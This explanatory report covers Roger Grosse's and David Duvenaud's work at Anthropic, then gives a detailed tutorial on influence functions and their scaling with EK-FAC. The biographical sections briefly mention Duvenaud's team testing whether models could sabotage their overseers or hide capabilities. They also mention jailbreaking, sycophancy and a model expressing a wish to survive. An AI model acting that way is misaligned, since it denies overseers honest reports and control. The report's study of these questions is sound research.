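# University of Toronto Professors at Anthropic, 2022–2024: Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud

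## The two professors and their arrangements with Anthropic

Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud are associate professors of computer science at the University of Toronto who specialise in deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds large neural networks. Both have kept their professorships while doing safety research at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models. Grosse joined in 2022 and still works there, mostly on methods for tracing a model's behavior back to the text it learned from. Duvenaud worked there from June 2023 to October 2024, then returned to Toronto. For most of that time he ran a small team that tested whether AI models could undermine the people supervising them.

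### From machine learning to AI safety

Grosse has a doctorate in computer science from MIT, according to his profile at MATS, a program that pairs junior researchers with mentors in AI safety. His early publications include a 2009 paper on convolutional deep belief networks, which learn to recognise images from unlabelled examples, and a 2015 paper on importance weighted autoencoders, both listed on his page at CIFAR, a Canadian research funder. In Toronto his group studied what makes neural networks train quickly or slowly, how well they handle data they have not seen before, and how a program could choose the settings that engineers otherwise tune by hand.

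Duvenaud's CV lists a doctorate from Cambridge, a postdoctoral post at Harvard and a Toronto professorship since July 2016. He is probably best known for neural ODEs, which replace the fixed stack of layers in an ordinary neural network with a differential equation that a numerical solver then solves. The 2018 paper on them won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. By then he and Grosse had been writing together for five years, starting with a 2013 paper on automatically finding the structure of statistical models.

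Duvenaud says he and Grosse also turned to AI safety together. He told Daniel Filan, who hosts an interview podcast on the subject, that around 2017 they decided "we were finally going to actually try to contribute to AI safety", and each took on PhD students. This is one participant's memory some seven years later, and his publications changed more slowly. The refereed papers in his CV for 2017 to 2022 are mostly about generative models, differential equations and optimization. *Tools for verifying neural models' training data*, from 2023, is the first whose title clearly relates to oversight of AI developers. Duvenaud acknowledged the lag, telling Filan that before Anthropic he had been a mainstream academic with an interest in advanced AI, someone the safety community hoped would join and lend it legitimacy.

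While still an assistant professor, Grosse gave his own reasons for working on AI safety in a statement on the *Roger Grosse* page of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He thought that people would probably build machines smarter than themselves within a few decades, and that a good outcome depended on preparing well in advance. He meant to work on safety as far as he could without lowering the quality of his research. One project under way, led by his PhD student Cem Anil, was the prover-verifier game, in which one network argues for an answer and a second judges it, under rules designed so that the first learns to give answers the second can check. Grosse also planned to study when a trained network might come to pursue a goal of its own.

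The professors' later work depends on the meaning of *alignment*. The Fields Academy, a graduate teaching program in Toronto, lists Grosse as the lecturer for the University of Toronto's AI alignment course. In Winter 2024, the course opened by defining alignment as a question of whether the goals that drive an AI system match human values (University of Toronto, *About This Course*, 2024). Researchers usually use the word more narrowly, to mean making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. Duvenaud's later argument starts from the difference between these two meanings. He grants that every system might serve its owner perfectly, but still expects people to lose influence.

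*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, also has a loose and a strict sense. In the course it meant a single system that can act competently across a broad range of domains, and by that definition today's chatbots are already a primitive case. In the strict sense, it means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Duvenaud has something like this in mind when he discusses a society that no longer needs human labor.

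### Two different arrangements

Duvenaud's CV lists him as "Team Lead, Alignment Evaluations" at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024. He writes there that he led five people in building tests to meet the company's commitments on "evaluation integrity". Those commitments are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published promises on testing and safeguards for more capable models. Evaluation integrity concerns whether test results can be trusted, since a capable enough model might hide what it can do. In the week he left, Duvenaud told Filan that he had been there a year and a half (by the CV it was sixteen or seventeen months) and settled on calling the stay an "extended sabbatical". He also said that he had run the team for most of his time there, so the single title in the CV probably covers some months before he took charge.

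Duvenaud vetted start-ups for the investment firm Radical Ventures from late 2019 and advised Cohere, a Toronto company that also builds language models, from January 2021. Both roles ended in June 2023, the month he began at Anthropic. He remained an adviser to Fable Therapeutics, a drug-design company he co-founded.

Grosse's arrangement is less clear. In the biography for his April 2024 Stanford talk, *Challenges in Scalable Training Data Attribution*, he gave his position as member of technical staff on Anthropic's alignment team since 2022. AI companies give that title to researchers and engineers of all ranks. Four months earlier, in *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) had introduced himself as a visiting researcher at the company. He may have changed status in between, but both titles could equally describe one post held by a professor whose main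 job is elsewhere.

Grosse was teaching in Toronto during this period. The University of Toronto's (2024) schedule for the alignment course lists a Monday lecture slot of nearly three hours and Friday office hours in Pratt 290F, the room Grosse gives as his office. His biographies mention no leave from the university and no end date at Anthropic. In January 2026, Goldberg (2026) reported for Toronto's Faculty of Arts & Science that he was dividing his time between Toronto and Silicon Valley, and in August 2026 his homepage still listed both jobs. This report covers 2022 to 2024 because both men had worked at Anthropic by the end of that period, but they did not go on a shared visit, and only Duvenaud left the company to return to the university.

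The university knew of both arrangements and promoted the two men during them. In June 2024 its Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which studies the social effects of new technology, named each of them to a five-year chair from 1 July. The announcement, *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024), described them as working with Anthropic "in addition to their academic roles". It credited Grosse with helping to develop a new safety tool there, and Duvenaud with designing tests and countermeasures for catastrophic misalignment in future models. In the university news service's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, Grosse argued that academics can ask more fundamental questions and do forward-looking research that may not be on any one company's critical path but still helps safety work at many of them.

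Grosse's position at Anthropic gave him access to the internal numbers of its models and the text they learned from. Tracing a model's behavior to its training data requires both, and Anthropic releases neither for its Claude models. Two of his students, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, worked with him at Anthropic on the project, which drew heavily on Bae's doctoral research, and Nelson Elhage built the core software. *Studying large language model generalization with influence functions*, published in 2023, estimates how a model would change if one more passage were added to its training text. Anil later finished his doctorate and became a research scientist on Anthropic's alignment team, so the professors were not the only link between the Toronto group and the company.

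Grosse's university research addressed the same problem. In December 2024 he won a two-year senior fellowship from the AI2050 program of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy. Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse* describes the project as research on safety cases, which are structured arguments a developer would use to show that a system is safe to use. He proposed to work out what a given stage of training had changed in a model, and to find or bound the probability of rare behavior such as carrying out a harmful plan.

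The table lists the posts and main papers in order. Most of this record comes from the professors themselves, through a CV, a homepage, interviews and talk biographies. The university's notices support it, though institutions commonly write such notices from information their staff supply. Serious errors are unlikely in job titles and dates but more likely in descriptions of what a team achieved, for which the papers are better evidence.

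| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2016 | Duvenaud becomes a professor at Toronto |
| About 2017 | Grosse and Duvenaud decide to work on AI safety, on Duvenaud's account |
| 2022 | Grosse joins Anthropic |
| June 2023 | Duvenaud joins Anthropic |
| 2023 | Grosse, Bae, Anil and colleagues publish the influence-function study |
| Early 2024 | Grosse teaches the alignment course in Toronto |
| 2024 | *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (Duvenaud a co-author) and *Many-shot jailbreaking* (both professors co-authors) appear at conferences |
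| 1 July 2024 | Both take up Schwartz Reisman chairs |
| October 2024 | Duvenaud's stay at Anthropic ends |
| 2024 | *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* reports his team's main work |
| December 2024 | Grosse wins the AI2050 fellowship |
| 2025 | Duvenaud and five co-authors publish *Gradual disempowerment* |
| August 2026 | Grosse still holds both posts |

### How a language model learns

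Both men work on language models, and understanding Grosse's work requires some idea of how these models learn. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. These pieces, called tokens, are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given the words "The first president of the United States was", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To produce a reply, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

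The model's predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers it combines with the input at each step of the calculation. In his 2023 talk, Grosse estimated that a modern model can have hundreds of billions of them. Training, not an engineer, sets their values through a long series of small corrections, and two quantities guide this process.

The first of these is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. The loss on a passage is the sum over its tokens, and training tries to make the average over all passages small:

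L(θ) = (1/N) × [ℓ(z₁, θ) + ℓ(z₂, θ) + … + ℓ(z_N, θ)]

Here θ is the list of all parameters, z₁ to z_N are the N training passages, and ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on a passage z.

The gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Suppose the entry for some parameter is 2. Raising the parameter by 0.001 would then raise the loss by about 0.002, so the training program lowers it slightly instead. It does this for all the parameters at once, using a small batch of passages:

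new θ = old θ − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The program then takes the next batch and repeats the calculation, many thousands of times.

Companies usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to continue almost any kind of writing, good or bad. Fine-tuning then trains it further on chosen material, such as example conversations or people's ratings of its answers, until it behaves as an assistant. Grosse's 2023 study dealt with pretrained models and their pretraining text. He said at the time that fine-tuning ultimately mattered more, because if language models ever began scheming against people, the cause would probably be some unintended effect of the fine-tuning objective.

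In either stage, a passage affects the model only by slightly changing most of its parameters at once, and thousands of later batches change them again. The finished network holds no record of which passage changed which parameter. A researcher who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer has the parameters and, inside the company, the training text, and must calculate how the two are connected.

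## How an influence function estimates the effect of one training example

An influence function estimates how a language model would differ if one passage had been left out of its training data. Measuring the difference directly would require training the model with and without the passage. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, called this prohibitively slow, because every passage tested needs its own training run. An influence function instead uses a single trained model and calculates how its parameters would respond to a very small change in the weight given to that passage during training.

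### From robust statistics to neural networks

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s, when researchers wanted to know whether a few unusual observations were driving their results. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied essentially the first derivative of an estimate, which is the rate at which the estimate changes as slightly more of the data falls at a given value. As that value gets more extreme, the rate grows without limit for an ordinary average but levels off for a trimmed average, which discards the highest and lowest observations.

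Hampel's curve describes an estimator applied to an idealised population. Cook (1986) thought it might hinder more than help an analyst with one particular dataset. He and others instead raised or lowered the weight of one observation and looked at how the fitted model changed. Their datasets were tiny by modern standards. A 1980 paper by Cook and Sanford Weisberg fitted a model with 10 parameters to 24 observations.

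Koh and Liang applied the method to machine learning, including neural networks. In one test, they trained a simple classifier to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. They had removed all but four young children from the training data, and three of those four had been readmitted. The classifier misclassified many children, but its parameters did not reveal why, since 14 of the 127 had larger values than the one for being a child. When Koh and Liang estimated how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

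### The derivation

Let L(θ) be the average loss over N training examples and θ* the parameters that make it smallest. Now add an example z with an adjustable weight ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ)

Statisticians call θ*(ε) the response function. At ε = 0, the new example has no effect and the optimal parameters are the original θ*. At ε = 1/N, it counts as much as each of the other examples, which amounts to adding one copy of it to the training set. A weight of −1/N removes an example already in the set. Retraining would find θ*(1/N) directly, whereas an influence function estimates it by extrapolating linearly from the slope of the response function at ε = 0.

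At any minimum the gradient is zero, so the new optimum satisfies

∇L(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient. If ε is small, the optimum moves only a small distance Δ away from θ*. Each gradient at the new position is then roughly its value at θ* plus its rate of change multiplied by Δ. For the average loss, that rate of change is the Hessian, written H. This is a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column for every parameter, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Substituting gives

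∇L(θ*) + HΔ + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ*) + ε ∇²ℓ(z, θ*) Δ ≈ 0

The opening term is zero, because θ* was a minimum of L. The closing term multiplies two small quantities, ε and Δ, so the derivation drops it. Solving what remains for Δ and dividing by ε gives the influence of z on the parameters:

influence on θ = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

The negative gradient, −∇ℓ, points in the direction that would reduce the loss on z fastest. Multiplying it by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, adjusts it for the rest of the training data. The resulting parameter shift is small in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because moving that way would quickly raise the loss on other examples. The shift is larger in flat directions, where moving has less effect on their loss.

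A list of billions of parameter changes means little by itself, so researchers choose a measurable output f, such as the loss on a test example. For a language model, f is usually based on the probability of a particular completion after a particular prompt, and the prompt and completion together form a query. The chain rule converts the parameter shift into a shift in f:

influence on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

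The raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Dividing the result by N gives the predicted change in f from adding one copy of z to the training set. If f is a loss, a negative number means the example helps. A researcher can calculate ∇fᵀH⁻¹ once and reuse it for every training example, which is the main reason this takes less computation than retraining.

Estimating a training example's influence takes more than measuring its resemblance to the query, as Koh and Liang showed with a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left H⁻¹ out of the formula, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the classifier recognise a test image of a 7. When they included H⁻¹, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful, apparently because the model represented them very differently from the test image.

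### A worked example

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and its loss on a training value x is ½(θ − x)². If the training values are 1, 2 and 3, the average loss is smallest at their mean, so θ* = 2. The gradient of the average loss is θ − 2, which rises by 1 whenever θ rises by 1, so H = 1.

Now we add a fourth example, x = 6. Its gradient at θ* is 2 − 6 = −4, so its influence on θ is −1 × (−4) = 4. One copy has weight 1/3, so the predicted parameter is 2 + 4/3 ≈ 3.33. Refitting the model gives the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6, which is 3. The estimated change has the right sign but is a third too large.

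If a data point with value 6 is added to 300 points whose mean is 2, the estimated new mean is 2 + 4/300 ≈ 2.01333. The exact new mean is 606/301 ≈ 2.01329, so the estimate overstates the change in the mean by one part in 300.

The gap comes from the term that the derivation dropped. For this model the response function has an exact formula, θ*(ε) = (2 + 6ε)/(1 + ε). It starts at 2 with slope 4 and flattens as ε grows, because the new example adds its own curvature and raises the total from 1 to 1 + ε. With ε = 1/3, dividing the predicted step of 4/3 by the total curvature of 4/3 gives a step of 1 and the right answer of 3.00. This corrected calculation is called a Newton step. It is exact here only because the loss is quadratic, and for most models it is just a better approximation.

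Predictions about outputs have a further error, because f may also be curved. Suppose f is the loss on a test value of 5. Its gradient at θ* is −3, so the influence on f is −(−3) × 1 × (−4) = −12. With three data points, the predicted change in f is −4, but f actually falls from 4.5 to 2.0, a change of −2.5. With 300 points, the predicted change is −0.0400 and the true change is −0.0398.

When an example is removed, the influence function makes the opposite error and underestimates the change. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, θ* = 3. The influence estimate for deleting the 6 is 2.25, but the true mean of the rest is 2.00. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) found this underestimate throughout their tests on image, text and sound classifiers, where they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. To reduce the error, they calculate a separate Newton step for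 each removed example and add the steps together. In the four-point case, this increases the estimated change from 0.75 to 1, which is exact.

They also found that the error depends on the number of examples relative to the number of parameters, so a large dataset alone does not make it small. When they shrank one dataset while keeping the model the same size, the ordinary estimate got steadily worse. Language models have enormous training sets but also enormous numbers of parameters, so the reassuring result for 300 points and one parameter does not necessarily apply to them.

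### Why the derivation fails for neural networks

The derivation needs a single best set of parameters, and it needs training to have reached it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition.

Grosse's 2021 lectures at the University of Toronto explained that most modern networks have more parameters than they need to fit their data, so infinitely many settings fit equally well. If we replace θ in the worked example with the sum of two parameters, a + b, then any pair that adds up to 2 is optimal, such as a = 1, b = 1 or a = 0, b = 2. The loss is flat along this line of solutions, so the Hessian has no inverse and H⁻¹∇ℓ is undefined. Adding x = 6 also has no single effect on a and b, because any pair with the new sum would be optimal.

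Engineers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save computing time or to avoid fitting the training data too closely. Suppose training in the 300-point example stopped at θ = 1.9. Adding x = 6 and training to the end would move the parameter to 2.01329, a shift of about 0.113. But 0.1 of that shift would come from the extra training alone, which would raise θ to 2 even without the new example. In a real network, the loss may also curve downwards in some directions at the stopping point. The Hessian then has negative eigenvalues, and the formula can give a parameter change that makes the fit worse.

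Koh and Liang knew about both problems. To handle the negative curvature, they added a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, a step known as damping. They tested the method on a network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. However, they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters, which is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

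Basu, Pope and Feizi later found, in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), that the estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones. Their accuracy also depended on the network's design, its training settings and the choice of test example.

### The Toronto reformulation

Grosse's group responded by examining what the calculation was really estimating. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, with Grosse as senior author, proposed replacing the original training objective with one that the existing parameters already minimise, even if training stopped early. They called the result the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Here θˢ stands for the parameters when training stopped, and h(θ, xᵢ) for the network's output on training input xᵢ. The PBRF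 is the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The sum over D penalises changes in the network's outputs on its training data. D is a Bregman divergence, named after the mathematician Lev Bregman. For old output yˢ, new output y and correct answer t, it equals

D(y, yˢ) = ℓ(y, t) − ℓ(yˢ, t) − ∇ℓ(yˢ, t)ᵀ (y − yˢ)

D is the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old output. Subtracting the straight line removes any remaining tendency to move the output toward the correct answers. D is therefore zero when the output stays the same, and never negative if the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the output, as the usual losses are. For squared error and the log-probability loss of language models, using D has the same effect as training the network on its own predictions instead of the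 true labels.

The term ε ℓ(z, θ) is unchanged from the classical version. A positive ε favours fitting z better, and a negative one favours fitting it worse. The proximity term, (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖², penalises the squared distance between the new parameters and the old ones. Its strength λ, which the researcher chooses, is the damping constant, now part of the objective. Because the divergence and the proximity term are zero at θˢ and never negative, θˢ minimises the objective when ε = 0, and the derivation can start from there.

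From that point the steps are the same as before, but the curvature matrix changes. The divergence depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs, so its second derivative has two parts. One involves the second derivatives of the network itself, multiplied by the slope of D with respect to the outputs. At θˢ that slope is zero, and this part disappears. The other part is the Gauss-Newton Hessian:

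G = average over the training data of Jᵀ H_y J

J records how much each output changes as each parameter changes, and H_y is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. G is the Hessian that would result if the network's outputs were a straight-line function of its parameters. Grosse was already teaching the connection before the paper appeared: the University of Toronto's *Taylor approximations* (2021), a chapter from his course, introduces G with influence functions as its first use. The influence on the parameters becomes

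influence on θ = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θˢ)

I is the identity matrix, so λI adds λ to the curvature in every direction. When the loss is convex in the outputs, G has no negative eigenvalues, so adding a positive λ makes them all positive and guarantees that the inverse exists.

With a very small λ, this formula handles both broken versions of the worked example. For the model with two parameters a = b = 1 and 300 data points, adding x = 6 raises each parameter by about 0.0067 and their sum by about 0.0133, in line with the one-parameter model. Damping gives the solution nearest the starting point. For the model that stopped at 1.9, the estimated shift is 4.1/300, or about 0.0137, which no longer includes the 0.1 due to unfinished training.

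With λ = 1, however, the total curvature is 2, so the estimated shift in the stopped model falls by half, to about 0.0068. The PBRF shift also falls by half, so the formula still estimates it closely. Bae and colleagues found the same trade-off in a small network, where stronger damping made the calculation a more accurate estimate of the PBRF but moved the PBRF further from the result of retraining.

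### What the estimate means after 2022

To test the reformulation, Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters. The proximity gap comes from damping, and the non-convergence gap from replacing the training objective with the divergence. Linearization error comes from using a linear approximation, and solver error from inverting the matrix only approximately. If the three gaps account for most of the mismatch, the formula is a good estimate of something other than retraining, whereas if the two errors do, it is inaccurate.

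The gaps were much larger than the linearization and solver errors, even in the least favorable case, a small two-layer transformer language model trained on the Penn Treebank (a standard collection of English text). Its three gaps were 58, 31 and 62, measured as average distance between the networks' outputs, while its linearization error was 5 and its solver error was 3. Both errors were closer to zero in the image classifiers.

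Bae and colleagues then deleted random training examples and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of actual change. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, for five networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting point | Further training from the trained parameters | PBRF |
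|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The retraining figures are probably noisy, since the experiments deleted only 20 examples per network and removing one digit among thousands has little effect. Agreement on the order of the examples was also weaker than the table suggests, and the order matters most to someone looking for the most influential ones. For LeNet, the rank correlation with the PBRF was 0.52.

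Even so, the contrast is too large to attribute to noise. It supports the claim that the formula estimates the PBRF well, at least in networks of this size. This claim is fairly modest, because the PBRF was built from the same ingredients as the formula. A high correlation between them shows that the linear approximation is good and that the matrix calculation works, but it cannot show that the PBRF is the quantity researchers should care about.

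Bae and colleagues argued that people mostly use influence functions to find important or mislabelled examples, which does not require an exact prediction of retraining. They also considered the effect of extra training a nuisance, so they thought the influence estimate might be more useful than the retrained model when training had stopped early. Their argument is convincing for finding bad data, but less so for explaining how a model came to behave as it does. For example, whether a model would express a wish to survive had it never read a certain novel is a question about retraining, and the PBRF does not answer it directly.

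Since 2022, the method has estimated how a finished model would change if it had to fit one example slightly better while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values. It is no longer meant to predict the model that would have resulted from training with or without the example from the start. In *Studying large language model generalization with influence functions*, Grosse, Bae, Anil and colleagues wrote that they expected their estimates to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a reorganisation of the model's internal representations. They tested their calculations against the PBRF and left open how well it captures the training effects that interested them.

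Other researchers still aim to estimate the effect of retraining. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) studies how removing data would change the whole range of models that a random training process might produce, rather than one particular model. This is appealing because two training runs on identical data can produce different models. Still, the PBRF has become a common reference point, partly because it takes much less computation than full retraining. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), for example, uses it as the standard for judging estimates of how whole groups of examples affect a model.

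The matrix G has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a language model with 52 billion parameters it would have more than 10²¹ entries. Grosse's team could use the formula at that scale only by approximating G.

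## Computing influence for models with billions of parameters

For each query, Grosse's team took f to be the logarithm of the probability of the completion given the prompt. With the damped matrix G + λI in place of the Hessian, the influence of a candidate passage z is

influence on f = −∇f(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θˢ)

Two parts of this formula take a lot of computation. One is the product of (G + λI)⁻¹ with the query's gradient ∇f, called an inverse-Hessian-vector product, which researchers compute once per query. The other is ∇ℓ, the gradient of the loss on a training passage, which they compute for every passage they consider. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. The largest model in *Studying large language model generalization with influence functions* was more than 170 times that size.

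### LiSSA, the older method

Nobody has to write down the inverse of G to multiply it by a vector. A program can multiply G itself by any vector v for about the cost of one gradient calculation, without ever storing the matrix. Koh and Liang exploited this with LiSSA, an algorithm from *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016), which was a method for training models faster. LiSSA starts with r₀ = v and repeats the step

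r_j = v + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) r_{j−1}

G̃ is an estimate of G from a small random batch of training data, and α is a scaling factor. If α is small enough that no eigenvalue of α(G̃ + λI) exceeds 1, αr_j converges to (G + λI)⁻¹v. The idea is the same as in the geometric series 1 + x + x² + …, which equals 1/(1 − x) when x is between −1 and 1.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the curvature G + λ is 2, v is 1 and α is 0.25. The successive values of r are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. Multiplying that limit by α gives 0.5, the correct value of v/(G + λ). Now suppose the curvature is only 0.02. With the same α, each step removes 0.5% of the remaining error. After 100 steps the estimate is about 20, while the correct value is 50, and reaching 49.7 takes about 1,000 steps.

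A neural network's loss is steep in some directions and flat in others, and the steepest direction limits the step size α, so LiSSA often needs thousands of steps. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), a later paper from Grosse's Toronto group, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues showed that stopping early has the same effect as extra damping and mostly harms the flat directions, which matter for good influence estimates. They also found LiSSA's settings hard to tune.

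For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang averaged 10 runs of 5,000 steps each. Each step used a single training example, so the procedure took little computation. On a language model, every step requires at least as much computation as a gradient calculation, and the whole procedure must be repeated for each new query.

### K-FAC: one small pair of matrices per layer

Grosse already had another way to invert a curvature matrix, called K-FAC. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced it to speed up neural network training. K-FAC replaces G with a simpler matrix whose inverse is easy to calculate, instead of approaching the inverse step by step.

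A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has a weight for each pair of input and output, so it has 4 million parameters. The part of G for this layer has a row and a column for each parameter, or 16 trillion entries. At four bytes per entry, this block would fill 64 terabytes.

The gradient for any weight has a simple form. If aᵢ is the value of input i and gⱼ is the rate at which the loss changes with output j, then the gradient for the weight connecting them is aᵢgⱼ. Each entry of the block is the average, over the data, of the product of two such gradients:

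entry for weights (i, j) and (k, l) = average of aᵢ gⱼ aₖ gₗ

(For this to equal G, the program must calculate the gradients for next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, not for the tokens that really came next.)

K-FAC makes two simplifications. It sets to zero every entry of G that links weights in different layers, which leaves one block per layer. Within a block, it replaces the average of the product with a product of averages:

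average of aᵢ gⱼ aₖ gₗ ≈ (average of aᵢ aₖ) × (average of gⱼ gₗ)

The averages on the right are the entries of two much smaller matrices, A and S. A is 1,000 × 1,000 and describes how the inputs vary together. S is 4,000 × 4,000 and does the same for the output gradients. The approximate block is their Kronecker product, A ⊗ S, formed by replacing each entry of A with S multiplied by that entry.

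The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. So there is no need to build the large block at all. If V is the layer's share of the vector v, arranged as a grid with 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the result is

S⁻¹ V A⁻¹

The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its size. Inverting both A and S takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ operations, roughly a billion times fewer than the 6.4 × 10¹⁹ needed for the full block. Training with K-FAC requires repeating the inversion as the weights change. For influence functions the weights are fixed, so the same inversion can be reused for every query.

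K-FAC simplifies the calculation by assuming that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients, which is generally false. Suppose a layer has a single weight and sees two kinds of token equally often. The input is 2 and the output gradient is 0 on the first kind, while the input is 0 and the output gradient is 1 on the second. The weight's gradient is the product of the two, so it is always 0, and the true curvature is 0. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input, 2, by the average squared output gradient, 0.5, and gets a curvature of 1. Martens and Grosse called this step a "major approximation" and doubted that it would become exact under any realistic assumptions. They defended it on practical grounds, because the approximate matrix looked broadly like the true one in a small digit classifier.

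### The eigenvalue correction

*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to remove part of this error with little computation. A curvature block, like any symmetric matrix, can be described by a set of perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors) and the curvature along each one (its eigenvalue). K-FAC builds each direction by combining one of A's 1,000 eigenvectors with one of S's 4,000, and calculates the curvature along it by multiplying the two corresponding eigenvalues. These 5,000 eigenvalues determine all 4 million curvatures, and there is no reason to expect the products to match the data.

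EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one directly, as the average squared gradient in that direction. In the single-weight example, this gives the right answer, 0. George and colleagues proved that, for the given directions, the measured values minimise the sum of squared differences from the true block, so EK-FAC is never a worse match than K-FAC by that standard. They also warned that a closer match to the matrix does not guarantee a more accurate result when multiplying by its inverse. This warning matters more for influence functions than for training.

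Damping also becomes easy. The program rotates v into the chosen directions, divides each component by its curvature plus the damping term λ, and rotates the result back. Grosse's team set λ separately for each layer, at one tenth of the layer's average curvature.

EK-FAC has to store the directions of A, the directions of S and one curvature per weight. For the example layer, that is

1,000² + 4,000² + 1,000 × 4,000 = 21 million numbers

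or 5.25 times the number of parameters. At four bytes each they take 84 megabytes instead of 64 terabytes. This is still a heavy load on top of a model that already fills many processors, and most of it comes from the 16 million entries for S. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the team therefore split both A and S into two blocks and ignored the links between them, which cuts the storage for the directions in half.

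Running LiSSA for more steps brings it closer to the exact answer. EK-FAC's error, however, comes from its assumptions, and Wang and colleagues pointed out that there is no simple way to reduce it with more computing power.

### Adapting it to language models

These language models are transformers, which alternate two types of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. The team calculated influence only through the MLP layers and treated all other parameters as fixed. They chose this approach because the MLP layers hold most of a transformer's parameters and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. They acknowledged that it probably missed some patterns of influence.

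Even the MLP layers did not fit K-FAC's assumptions. A transformer applies the same weights to every token in a passage, so the gradient for a weight is a sum of products aᵢgⱼ, one for each token. The size of the squared sum depends on how correlated these products are across tokens. For a passage of 512 tokens, the average square is 512 times that of a single token if the products are independent, and 512² (about 262,000) times if they are identical. A single correction factor would not work, because the correlation probably differs from one direction to another. Contributions related to grammar might be nearly independent from token to token, while those related to the topic of the passage would tend to point the same way.

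To address this, the team calculated A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measured the curvatures with the exact gradients, summed over the whole passage. This makes the curvature along each chosen direction correct on average, but the directions themselves are still wrong if the dependencies between tokens do not line up with them.

Setting the links between layers to zero made the total influence of a passage a sum with one term per layer, so the team could see which layers contributed most. The gradient of the passage is also a sum over its tokens, so they could divide the influence among tokens as well. The token scores need careful interpretation because attention carries information between tokens, and an update at one position may reflect text elsewhere in the passage. The score for predicting a token also falls on the token before it. In a passage containing "President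 George Washington", for example, the high score may appear on "President", because that is where the model learns to predict "George".

### Searching the training text

With EK-FAC, the query side of the formula took little compute, but the gradients of the training passages were still expensive. Calculating them for a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which meant millions of dollars for models of that time. A search that handled one query at a time would incur that cost again for every query. The team tried two ways to avoid this expense.

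The simpler method was to discard most of the corpus before calculating any gradients. They used TF-IDF, a standard text search technique that scores a passage by the tokens it shares with the query and gives more weight to rare ones. In a corpus of a million passages, their formula gives a weight of about 9.2 to a token that appears in 100 passages and 0.7 to one that appears in half of them. They kept the 10,000 passages with the highest scores and calculated influence only for those.

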